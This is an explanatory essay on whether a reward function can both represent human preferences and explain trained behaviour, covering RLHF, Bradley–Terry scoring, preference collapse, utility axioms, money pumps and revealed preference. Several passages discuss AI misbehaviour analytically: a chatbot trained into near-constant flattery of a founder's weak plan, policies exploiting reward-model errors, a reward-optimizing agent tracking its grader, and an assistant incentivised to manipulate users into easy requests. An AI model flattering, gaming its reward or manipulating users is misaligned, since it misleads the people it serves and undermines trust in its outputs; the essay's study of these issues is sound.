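# Can a reward function both represent what people prefer and explain what a trained agent does?

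## What is a reward function, and what two jobs is it given?

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each situation, action or reply, where a higher number means better by that rule. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn high numbers. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, reward functions have two jobs. Researchers use them to represent what people prefer, giving higher numbers to answers people would rather have. Developers also use them to produce behaviour, by training a system until it acts in ways that earn high numbers.

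A reward function can record people's preferences accurately and still train a system to behave in a way that matches no one's preferences very well, as a short calculation will show once some terms are defined. It is natural to treat the two jobs as one, because a system trained on an accurate record of people's preferences ought to do what people prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that turned language models into usable chatbots, rests on roughly that assumption.

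### States, actions and return

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers train language models, introduces the basic terms with a thermostat. The temperature of the room, say 65°F, is the state. The thermostat has two actions, turning the heater on and turning it off. Its policy is its rule for choosing between them, which is close to random at the start of training. The reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. After each action the room warms or cools, which puts the thermostat in a new state, and the cycle repeats. Over many rounds the policy shifts towards heating the room when it is cold, because that earns more reward. The reward function mentions only the temperature, so the thermostat has to learn when to use the heater through training.

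Training is meant to increase the return, which is the sum of rewards over a course of action. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 now, as 0.9 one step later and as 0.81 the step after that. An estimate of the return still to come is called "value", an unfortunate name because people who write about alignment also use the word for a moral principle. Lambert notes that papers on RLHF use both senses and do not always distinguish them.

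A chatbot is a simpler case. The state is the user's prompt, the action is the whole reply, and the policy is the set of probabilities that the language model gives to possible replies. In the standard setup, one reply ends the episode, so there are no later rewards to discount and the return equals the reward. But the reward is harder to specify than it is for a warm room, because nobody has a formula for a good answer to "What do you think of my business plan?" Developers therefore learn the reward function from people.

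### From comparisons to a policy

The pipeline starts with a language model that developers have already tuned on example answers, so that it responds to questions instead of just continuing the text. People then compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which is a reward function learned from data, usually a neural network that reads a prompt and a reply and gives a single score. Finally, they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method became the template, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the last stage, according to Lambert.

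Fitting scores to choices requires a choice rule, an assumed link from a person's reward function to what they pick, mistakes included. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every reply a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B equal to A's share of their combined strength. With each strength written as the exponential of a score r, the rule becomes

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

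Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers adjust the network to make people's recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, so when people disagree, the fitted gap between the scores reproduces the proportion who chose each option.

Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score changes no probability. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that even adding a different constant for each prompt leaves the predicted choices and the best policy unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing on its own. We also can't tell from these comparisons whether the winning reply to a prompt was good or only less bad than the other.

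The last stage does not simply maximise the score. It maximises

average reward − b × (drift from the starting policy)

where the drift is a quantity called the KL divergence: how much more probable the policy's own replies have become since the start, on a logarithmic scale and on average. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes b as a price on moving away from the starting policy. A high price keeps the model near where it began, and a low one leaves it free to chase reward. Developers charge it because the reward model is accurate only on text like that in its comparisons. Without the penalty, training can end in a narrow set of replies that score well by exploiting the reward model's errors.

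This objective has an exact solution:

probability of a reply ∝ starting probability × exp(r / b)

At the best policy, shifting a little probability from one reply to another cannot improve the objective. So the reward minus b times the logarithm of the factor by which a reply's probability has grown must be the same for every reply, and rearranging that condition gives the formula. Real training runs only approximate the formula.

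Training has also changed since InstructGPT. Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but has the same optimum. Developers now add long stages of reinforcement learning in which a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code. They often train several specialist models and merge their skills into one. Learning from comparisons is now one of several stages, and these two formulas are still the standard account of it.

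### A flattering reply and a frank one

Suppose a founder asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. One possible reply flatters the plan, and another is frank about its faults. Shown both, 70% of people pick the flattering reply. Under Bradley–Terry, the fitted score gap is the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3, or about 0.85. The example is invented, but the pipeline uses the same arithmetic. How the gap affects the trained policy's replies depends on b and on the starting policy.

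| Strength of the drift penalty (b) | Flattering replies after training, from an even start | Flattering replies after training, from a start of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

From an even start, the policy happens to match the split among people at b = 1, and it flatters about 84% of the time at b = 0.5. At b = 0.1 it almost never gives the frank reply, even if the model began by being frank nine times in ten. The gap is 0.85 in every row. That gap describes the people exactly, but training on it with a small b produces a policy that gives the same kind of reply nearly every time.

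Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general version for two replies: the trained probability is proportional to the starting probability times the share of people who prefer the reply, raised to the power 1/b. They report that developers typically set b between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises that share to between the 10th and the 100th power. An 80/20 split at b = 0.1 becomes 99.9999% against 0.0001%. With no penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the top-scored reply, so even a 51/49 split would go entirely to the majority. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this "preference collapse". The starting policy can also cause collapse, because a reply that begins with zero probability stays at zero whatever its score. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models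 with RLHF* (2024) reports collapse of this sort, caused by a lopsided starting policy, in experiments on two small language models.

Slocum and colleagues think the amplification is often a fault. They trace it to the drift penalty, which both holds the policy near its start and preserves variety, and they give these two effects separate weights. When the weight on variety is 1, the policy's output matches the split among people, apart from the pull of the starting policy. But quality begins to fall when variety gets too much weight, and they found that an intermediate setting worked best. Noise may be part of the reason. Raters disagreed with each other 37% of the time in the comparison data used for training, and much of that may be error, in which case siding heavily with the majority reduces the noise. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people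 believe. A model should know about it, but nobody wants the model to assert it in half of its answers.

Whether 99.98% flattery is a distortion depends on why 70% of choices favour the flattering reply. Seven in ten founders may want encouragement while the other three want criticism. Every founder may mildly prefer the flattering reply and pick it seven times in ten. Or they may all want the most useful reply, and 70% mistakenly think the flattering one is. The fitted gap is 0.85 in all three cases, but the right behaviour for a chatbot is arguably different in each.

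RLHF gives one number several jobs because it joins traditions that used such numbers differently. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces three of them. Utility theory, from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662 through Bentham and Ramsey to von Neumann and Morgenstern, supplied the idea that a number can represent how much someone wants an outcome. The terms "reward" and "reinforcement" come from the study of animal learning, where Thorndike and Skinner looked at how consequences change what an animal does next. Control theory, especially Bellman's work in the 1950s, supplied the mathematics for maximising a sum over time in systems with a clear and stable goal. Human preferences drift and vary with context, but the RLHF pipeline treats the reward model's score as if it were at once a measure of what people want, a reinforcer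 of behaviour and a stable goal to maximise.

### Three senses of "normative model"

Researchers often call a reward function a normative model, meaning a model of how things ought to be. They use the phrase to make at least three different claims.

In decision theory, rationality usually means consistent choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes normative decision theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside which values and preferences are appropriate. Someone who always wants flattery meets this standard, but someone who prefers a flattering reply to a frank one, the frank one to silence, and silence to the flattering one violates it. The orthodox version is expected utility theory, which holds that one should choose the act whose possible outcomes have the highest average utility, weighted by their probability. The encyclopedia's *Normative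 Theories of Rational Choice* points out that economists often use the same theory to describe how people do choose. Every reward function meets the consistency standard because it scores outcomes with numbers, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C. A reward model fitted to people with circular preferences will therefore make those preferences look more consistent than they are.

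"Normative" can also describe an idealised account of what a particular person prefers, with their mistakes removed. The post *normative assumptions need not be complex* uses the word this way, because the behaviour of someone who may be irrational does not determine what they want, and an observer needs extra assumptions to single out a reasonable reward function. Suppose the founder picked the flattering reply, but would have picked the frank one had she known that she would lose her savings on the plan. Her informed preference is what she would prefer with full information and after careful reflection. A model of it scores the frank reply higher, but that score is still a claim about her and could be false.

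A claim about what ought to be pursued goes further. Even if the founder knows everything relevant and would still rather have comfort, an accurate account of her preferences does not settle whether an assistant should comfort her. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object that alignment research tends to conflate claims that each need their own defence: that utility describes human behaviour, that rationality consists in maximising it, and that AI systems ought to satisfy preferences. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick are similarly cautious. They use the term "reward model" because the model serves as a target for optimisation, and they do not assume that it represents human values accurately.

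### Four ways reward can bear on behaviour

We also need to clarify the other job, producing behaviour. If the trained chatbot flatters the founder, what role did reward play?

The weakest claim is that reward acted as a training signal. During training, the algorithm used the score to change the network's weights, which made some replies more probable. After training, the chatbot that talks to the founder runs without a reward model. Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that we should think of reward in general this way. He says that reward shapes the agent as a chisel shapes wood, and that it is a mistake to read it as a statement of how good outcomes are.

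Some systems do use an objective to choose their actions. A developer can have a model draft twenty replies, score them all and send only the best, so changing the scoring rule changes behaviour at once, without retraining. Even then, the objective may not be the reward function used in training. The post *Reward Function Design* makes this point about agents that plan ahead, which generally judge a plan by a learned estimate of future reward and receive the true reward only after acting. Its example is a person who avoids an addictive drug because their learned evaluation of the plan to take it is negative, even though taking it would be rewarding.

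An agent might also aim at reward itself. Turner's test is a choice between reward without the task and the task without reward, such as getting the reward for eating pizza without eating any, or eating the pizza without getting the reward. He calls an agent that reliably chooses the reward a reward optimizer. A chatbot of this kind would flatter the founder because flattery scores well, and would become frank once it believed that the grader, whatever scores its output, had started to score frankness higher. A chatbot that had only acquired a habit of flattery would keep flattering, though the two could be indistinguishable in ordinary conversation.

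Lastly, a reward function can serve as an as-if description, which fits the agent's behaviour without implying that anything inside the agent corresponds to it. Such descriptions are easy to find. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula for the trained policy to get a reward function for any policy that gives every reply some probability. The reward for each reply is b times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The policy is exactly optimal for that function, whether its weights came from RLHF or were set at random.

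## When can preferences be written as a reward function?

Almost any policy is optimal under some reward function, but there may be no reward function that represents a person's preferences. This is because people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and sometimes cannot rank two options. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which preferences can be represented by giving each option a single number. Lambert describes their theorem as the theoretical justification for building reward functions out of preferences, and adds that several of its assumptions are doubtful in RLHF.

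### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The theorem is about lotteries, which are options whose outcomes have known probabilities, such as a coin flip between tea and coffee. A sure thing is a lottery with one outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, von Neumann and Morgenstern had objective chances in mind. The theorem requires preferences over lotteries to meet four conditions, called axioms. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) illustrates them with fruit and chocolate.

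Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, a person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. It allows someone to be equally happy with an apple or a banana, but it rules out having no view about how the two compare.

Transitivity rules out cycles. If you like an apple at least as much as a banana, and a banana at least as much as chocolate, you must like an apple at least as much as chocolate.

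Independence means that your preference between two lotteries shouldn't depend on an outcome they both give with the same probability. Suppose you prefer an apple to a banana, and you can flip one of two coins with the same weighting. Both give you chocolate on tails. On heads, one gives you an apple and the other a banana. You should prefer the apple coin however the coins are weighted, because the chance of chocolate is the same either way.

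Continuity means that if someone ranks one option between two others, some gamble between the best and the worst is as good to them as the middle one. A pedestrian who crosses a busy road for an ice cream accepts a tiny chance of death for a small pleasure. Someone who wants the ice cream but would give it up to avoid even the smallest chance of death violates continuity.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function, a number for each outcome, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. An outcome's number comes from finding a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the person likes exactly as much. Suppose a traveller's best option is a week at the beach, with a utility of 1, and her worst is a week at home, with a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between a city weekend and a lottery with a 70%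 chance of the beach and a 30% chance of home, the city weekend has a utility of 0.7. The unit and the zero point are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit, but the city is 70% of the way from home to the beach on any such scale. If home were 20 and the beach 100, the city would be 76.

The spacing between utilities therefore reflects attitudes to gambles. In RLHF, the spacing between a reward model's scores comes from how often people pick one reply over another, and raters do not compare gambles between replies. So even if every rater satisfied the axioms, the theorem alone would not show that the reward model's scores form a utility scale.

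### From whole outcomes to rewards over time

For an agent that acts over many steps, an outcome is the whole history of what it observed and did. A utility function gives that history one score, while reinforcement learning needs a reward at each step. In 2004, the reinforcement learning researcher Richard Sutton formulated the reward hypothesis, which is the claim that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward received at each step.

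A trivial way to turn utilities into rewards is to make the reward for each step the change in the utility of the history so far. If the traveller's trip has a utility of 0.3 after the flight and 0.9 after the first swim, the reward for the swim is 0.6, and the rewards add up to the utility of the whole trip. But the reward for the swim then depends on everything that came before it, while standard reinforcement learning methods use a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action.

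Bowling and colleagues show that a Markov reward requires a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Put the same first step in front of two possible futures. The strength of the person's preference between the futures may shrink, but it must shrink by a factor γ that depends only on that step and is the same for every pair of futures. If γ is 1, a dull train ride before either of two holidays leaves the difference between the holidays as it was. Preferences are only rankings, so the axiom has to express strength through gambles. With γ at 1, the traveller must be indifferent between these two coin flips:

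- heads, the train and then the beach; tails, the city with no train
- heads, the train and then the city; tails, the beach with no train

Given the other four axioms, the fifth yields a formula:

u(step, then future) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(future)

If the empty future, in which nothing more happens, has utility zero, and r(step) is the utility of the step followed by nothing, then the utility gap between any future and the empty one is u(future). Putting the step before both multiplies that gap by γ(step), so the step followed by the future has utility r(step) + γ(step) × u(future). Applying this formula repeatedly to the rest of the history gives a discounted sum of rewards. The converse also holds, so on Bowling and colleagues' reading, the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards is true for exactly the preferences that satisfy all five axioms.

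In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) start from memoryless preferences, meaning that someone who prefers one future to another still prefers it after any first step. They show that these preferences can be represented by a reward for each step and a multiplier on the value of everything that follows, and that an undiscounted sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

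### A goal that summed rewards cannot express

Some simple goals fail this condition. Suppose a robot takes two steps, each to the left or to the right, and its owner accepts only left-left and right-right. Write r1 for the reward on the first step and r2 for the reward on the second. Both accepted routes must earn more than both rejected ones, so the accepted pair together must earn more than the rejected pair:

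r1(L) + r2(L) + r1(R) + r2(R) > r1(L) + r2(R) + r1(R) + r2(L)

The same four numbers appear on both sides, so the inequality is impossible. Discounting the second step does not help, because it multiplies every r2 term by the same factor. In terms of the axioms, the owner prefers left after a left step and right after a right step, so the first step reverses the preference between the same two futures.

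The example is a small version of a result that Abel, Dabney and colleagues proved in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered three ways to specify a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies and a ranking of histories. For each, they found tasks that no Markov reward function can express, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where any direction will do. They also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some of the sets had no suitable reward function. They give an efficient algorithm that determines whether a suitable reward function exists and finds one if it does. The designer has to know the environment, though, because some tasks have a reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both.

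The usual reply is to let the reward depend on history. The owner can then give a reward of 1 for a second step that matches the first and 0 otherwise, which solves the problem but requires memory. Ten left-or-right steps make 1,024 possible histories and thirty make more than a billion, which is why Abel and colleagues doubt that general history-based rewards are reasonable to learn. Bowling and colleagues point out that, in the worst case, computing the reward requires a complete record of the past, which may be more than any bounded agent or observer can manage.

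The state often needs much less extra information than that. The robot's owner needs to add only one fact, the direction of the first step. This works whenever the designer knows which part of the past matters. It is harder for the cases that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention, such as keeping a promise or valuing a coherent life story, because somebody has to decide in advance what to record. In the standard RLHF setup, this difficulty doesn't arise within a single chatbot reply, because the reward model scores the reply as a whole. It can therefore give consistent British or consistent American spelling a higher score than a mixture.

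### Allais choices and options that people cannot rank

The earlier axioms are also open to doubt. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais published a famous test of one of them, independence. In the version below, each row is a lottery and each column shows what the lottery pays with a given probability.

| Lottery | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing |
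| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A over B because A is certain, and D over C because 10% and 11% feel much alike and $5 million is far more than $1 million. But A and B have the same first column, as do C and D, and in the other columns A is identical to C and B to D. Under independence, anyone who prefers A to B must also prefer C to D. No utility function fits both of these common choices, because choosing A over B means that 0.11 × u($1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u($5 million) + 0.01 × u(nothing), and choosing D over C means that it is smaller.

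We can keep the independence axiom by redescribing the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million is arguably worse than just getting nothing, and if the two count as different outcomes, the choices no longer conflict with the axiom. This is similar to letting rewards depend on history, and it also has a drawback. If we may split outcomes as finely as we like, independence no longer rules out any set of choices.

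Completeness fails when someone has a preferential gap, meaning that they neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine someone who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may have a preferential gap. If the options were tied, an extra $100 for staying would make the person prefer to stay, but someone with a gap would probably still have no preference.

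Giving each option a single utility can't represent someone who has no preference between staying and moving, and still has none when staying comes with a small bonus. If the two options have equal utilities, the bonus makes staying better than moving. If their utilities are unequal, the person already had a preference before the bonus. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes more generally that a reward function can encode only goals without incomparable options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023) as evidence that real people have such gaps in their preferences, and conclude that utility functions are at best approximations. As one alternative, they suggest giving each option a range instead of a number. If staying covers 3 to 7 and moving covers 4 to 8, the ranges overlap and the person has no preference.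 After a small bonus, the ranges still overlap.

### Are the axioms standards of rationality?

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) raises the question of whether goals that do not fit the axioms are unreasonable or the axioms are too strict. Bowling and colleagues defend the axioms as conditions on goals, not descriptions of behaviour. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people systematically depart from expected utility, but a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. This defence suits someone who sees a mistake in their answers to the Allais table and changes one, but it is less convincing for someone who understands the conflict and stands by both choices. To call that person irrational, we need an argument that breaking the axioms is a mistake.

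The best-known argument is the money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) begins with someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This person starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with A again and less money, although in every trade they preferred what they got to what they gave up.

One objection is that they could foresee this and refuse the first trade. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, respond with a pump for people who plan ahead. Unlike earlier pumps of this kind, it doesn't rely on the doubtful assumption that someone who has already acted irrationally will still trust herself to act rationally later.

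In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson regards money-pump arguments as compelling for completeness, transitivity and independence, but makes a weaker claim for continuity. The argument for completeness is open to a simple reply, though. In that argument, the person who cannot rank staying against moving starts with the option to stay and an extra $100. She may swap this for moving, since she does not prefer what she has. She may then swap moving for staying without the bonus, for the same reason. She has lost $100 through two trades that each seemed permissible.

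But she can avoid the loss if she never accepts an option worse than one she has already given up. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes this kind of rule, and according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, Petersen (2023) has formalised one that protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps. To exclude such rules, Gustafsson needs decision-tree separability, the premise that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen, not on offers the person has already passed up. The forum post *money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* criticises this assumption. It is hard to see why it should be irrational to remember an offer you turned down and act on that memory.

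In *there are no coherence theorems*, Thornley stresses that the conclusions of money-pump arguments are not theorems. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem follows mathematically from its axioms, whereas a money-pump argument needs substantive assumptions about how agents should choose, and these may be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers do not think rationality requires completeness. Most decision theorists ask only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning the gaps can be filled without violating the other conditions. The case against cyclic preferences is therefore much stronger than the case against incomplete ones.

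Preferential gaps might even be useful in a machine. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an assistant that gets a different reward function for each request and maximises the sum. It has an incentive to manipulate its user into making requests that are easy to satisfy. It would not have this incentive if it could rank outcomes only within a given sequence of requests and had preferential gaps between different sequences. They admit that nobody yet knows how to build such an assistant at scale.

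### Is one number enough?

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes the bolder hypothesis that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover them, and some social intelligence to bluff other squirrels about where the nuts are. The paper's main example from AI is AlphaZero, which learned sophisticated strategies for Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. The paper distinguishes its hypothesis, which is about the abilities that emerge when an agent pursues any one goal in a rich enough world, from Sutton's reward hypothesis that rewards can express every goal.

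They also say that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) dispute this in *Scalar reward is not enough*. Weighted sums miss some sensible compromises. Suppose one taxi service scores 10 for speed and 0 for comfort, a second scores 0 for speed and 10 for comfort, and a third scores 4 for each. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two services gets a weighted score of 5 or more, while the third gets 4. A passenger who cares most about each service's lower score would choose the third, but no weighting produces that choice.

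This shows a limit of weighted sums, but a single number can still represent the preference. A reward at the end of the trip equal to the lower of the two scores would favour the balanced service. Vamplew and colleagues give a stronger example, lexicographic preferences, which put one objective strictly first and use another only to break ties. If no gain in speed can make up for any increase in the risk of injury, there is no break-even gamble, so continuity fails. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops an axiomatic theory of rewards for such preferences.

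Constraints can also violate independence. Suppose a taxi firm wants the fastest service that averages at most 10 crashes per million days. Cautious driving causes 5 and brisk driving causes 15, so the firm prefers cautious driving. Now suppose a coin flip determines each day whether the taxi drives or stays in the garage. Brisk driving then averages 7.5 crashes, which is within the limit, and the firm prefers it because it is faster. Mixing both options with staying in the garage has reversed the preference. The numbers are invented, but Bowling and colleagues construct a reversal of the same form.

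Skalse and Abate, in *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, take such cases as a refutation. They prove that no scalar Markov reward can express certain tasks with several objectives, certain risk-averse tasks, and certain "modal" tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. Bowling and colleagues treat similar cases as violations of particular axioms. In their risk-averse example, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. If it dislikes variation enough, it chooses the number it did not receive, so that the total is always 1. This preference violates the fifth axiom, but adding the first number to the state removes the violation. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether a goal that violates the axioms still counts as a goal in the relevant sense.

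Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. An animal's brain values food more when it is hungry and water more when it is thirsty, so the relative value of the two keeps changing. But a reward function can include hunger in the state, so this is better evidence about how brains are organised than about what one number can express. Their practical argument is more persuasive. Separate scores for safety, speed and cost are easier to specify than a single number that combines them correctly, and they let people inspect the trade-offs and change them later. They add that calling a squirrel a maximiser of "survival" doesn't explain the mechanisms behind its behaviour or help an engineer find a reward that would make a robot behave like a squirrel.

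### What a representation theorem leaves open

A utility function can also describe a person's preferences without explaining how she chooses. The traveller's utility of 0.7 for the city weekend came from her preferences, so using it to explain them would be circular. If her choices satisfy the axioms, she behaves as if she were comparing average utilities, but she may be following habits, consulting a friend or weighing reasons without putting numbers on them.

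The theorem also doesn't give a reason to satisfy anyone's preferences. Someone who consistently prefers that others suffer can meet all four axioms and therefore have a utility function. This is part of why Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would align assistants with agreed norms instead of preferences.

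## Does choosing something mean preferring it?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem starts from a person's preferences and gives the conditions under which numbers can represent them. But an observer usually sees only what the person does, and has to infer preferences from choices. One proposal is that preferring one thing to another just is choosing it, so there is nothing to infer. This idea grew out of the theory of revealed preference, which the American economist Paul Samuelson began in 1938.

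### Samuelson's axiom

In the 1930s, economists explained what people buy by how much utility it gives them, but many thought utility couldn't be measured. According to Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to derive the same conclusions about demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. Under his main restriction, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, someone who chooses coffee when they could have had tea must never choose tea when they could have had coffee.

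Suppose a café has a different menu each day, and two customers each take one drink.

| Drinks on the menu | Ana takes | Ben takes |
|---|---|---|
| coffee, tea, juice | coffee | coffee |
| coffee, tea | coffee | tea |
| coffee, juice | coffee | coffee |
| tea, juice | tea | tea |

Ana satisfies the axiom, and her choices define a ranking with coffee first, tea second and juice last. Ben violates it, because he took coffee from the full menu when he could have had tea, and later took tea when he could have had coffee. His choices between pairs also form a ranking (tea, then coffee, then juice), but adding juice to the menu makes him switch from tea to coffee.

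Anyone who satisfies the axiom on every menu behaves as if they had a complete and transitive ranking and always took the highest-ranked option available. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a book chapter on how economists model choice, sketches a proof, which is short for someone who takes exactly one thing from each menu. Suppose they have chosen coffee when tea was available, and tea when juice was available. If they are then offered all three, they can't take tea, because they once chose coffee over it, and they can't take juice, because they once chose tea over it. So they take coffee, which puts coffee above juice, as transitivity requires.

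Completeness is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Someone who cannot rank staying in a poor democracy against moving to a rich autocracy still has to do one or the other. If choosing an option means preferring it, whichever they do counts as their preference, so this definition rules out the preferential gaps described in the previous section.

Real shoppers never face every possible menu, because prices and budgets determine what else they could have bought. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker showed that stronger consistency conditions on purchases imply everything about demand that utility theory implies. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit utility functions to observed choices and use them to predict choices from new menus, much as developers fit a reward model to comparisons and apply it to new replies.

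If Ana takes coffee seven times in ten and tea the other three from the same menu, she counts as indifferent between them under the theorem, but the Bradley–Terry model gives coffee a score 0.85 higher than tea's. Reward models therefore need a choice rule, which Samuelson's axiom does not supply.

### Three claims about choice and preference

Nobody disputes the mathematics. The dispute is over what it implies about preferences, and it is easy to run together three claims.

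The boldest view is that preference is nothing but a pattern of choice. On this view, saying that Ana prefers coffee to tea means only that she takes coffee when both are available. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, call this kind of view behaviourism and contrast it with mentalism, the view that preferences and beliefs are real states that help to produce behaviour. Behaviourism about economics is less strange than it sounds. As Beck notes, an economist can tell a waiter that she prefers red wine and mean something about her mind, as long as she uses the word differently in her models.

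The claim that choice is evidence of preference is much safer. Hardly anyone denies it, but it presupposes that preference is something besides the choice. In 1973 the economist Amartya Sen argued that the rationale for the revealed preference approach was that choices reveal underlying preferences, not that they let us do without them. *Private and Public Preferences* illustrates the difference with a man who joins a riot against the government. He would rather riot than not, which is a truism, but that doesn't mean he wants a new government, because he may just think it dangerous to stay on the sidelines.

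A third claim, about method, is that a science of behaviour needs no evidence except choices. The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended this in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". Dietrich and List answer that limiting a science's evidence does not limit its subject. Archaeologists work from old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Likewise, an economist could look only at choices and still study minds. Dietrich and List also see no reason to accept the limit, because what people say about their reasons is evidence too.

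### The argument from belief

The philosopher Daniel Hausman made the best-known objection to the boldest claim. In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory* (2000), he argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference.

1. What people choose depends on what they believe about their options as well as on what they prefer.
2. So the same choices fit many different pairs of beliefs and preferences.
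3. If preference were nothing but choice, a person's choices would settle their preferences without any information about their beliefs.

It follows that preference is not just choice. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates the first two premises with the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet in her family's tomb and poisons himself because he thinks she is dead. She has only taken a potion that simulates death, so they could still have eloped. If preference is choice, then Romeo preferred death to eloping with Juliet. His action fits that preference if he knew she was alive, but it also fits a preference for eloping if he believed she was dead.

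The second premise is open to question because a rich enough record of choices can sometimes reveal both beliefs and preferences. If a person's preferences are stable and satisfy the axioms of expected utility, an observer can in principle work out the person's utilities and probabilities from their choices among bets. But the observer has to assume that the person understands each bet and expects it to pay out as described. For example, someone who suspects that the bookmaker will not pay may turn down a bet on an outcome they think likely.

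A defender of revealed preference can also reply that "preference" is a technical term in economics, and that in this sense Romeo's choice reveals a preference for death over eloping, whatever we say in ordinary conversation. Because he dies, he makes no later choice that could violate the weak axiom. The chapter responds that economists may define terms as they like, but only if they then use them as defined, and here they do not. Shares in private prisons rose when Donald Trump won the presidency in 2016, because Hillary Clinton had proposed closing such prisons. Economists explain the rise by investors' beliefs and their preference for higher returns. Nobody could simply choose higher returns, so that preference is not a pattern in anyone's choices.

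Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others do, has the same difficulty. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy decides whether to propose to Elizabeth, and Elizabeth then decides whether to accept. Suppose Darcy likes acceptance best, not proposing second and rejection least. To predict whether he will propose, a game theorist needs to know how he ranks acceptance and rejection. But Darcy never chooses between those two outcomes, because Elizabeth makes that choice.

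We could say instead that Darcy prefers acceptance because he would choose it if the choice were his. That accounts for preferences about things people don't get to choose, but hypothetical choices are no easier to observe than states of mind. They also depend on what the person believes. Suppose King Charles had a blue button that kept the United States in NATO and a red one that took it out. We couldn't predict which he would press without knowing what he thought the buttons did.

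### Politeness and commitment

Sen's cases raise a different problem, because nobody in them is mistaken. In one, which Dietrich and List discuss, a dinner guest can take a large, a medium or a small apple. He would take the large one at home, but here he takes the medium one out of politeness. If the large apple is gone, he takes the small one. This violates the weak axiom, since he chose the medium apple when the small one was available, then chose the small one when the medium one was available.

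Calling the guest irrational would be uncharitable. He may follow a rule against taking the largest of anything, or he may want his hosts to think well of him. He may also have elaborate preferences about apples in company. These explanations all fit his choices at the table, but they imply different choices in other situations. If he only wants his hosts' approval, for example, he might take the large apple when nobody is looking. Dietrich and List conclude that there can be a right answer about why he took the medium apple even when the choices recorded so far do not determine it, and that asking him is one way to look for it.

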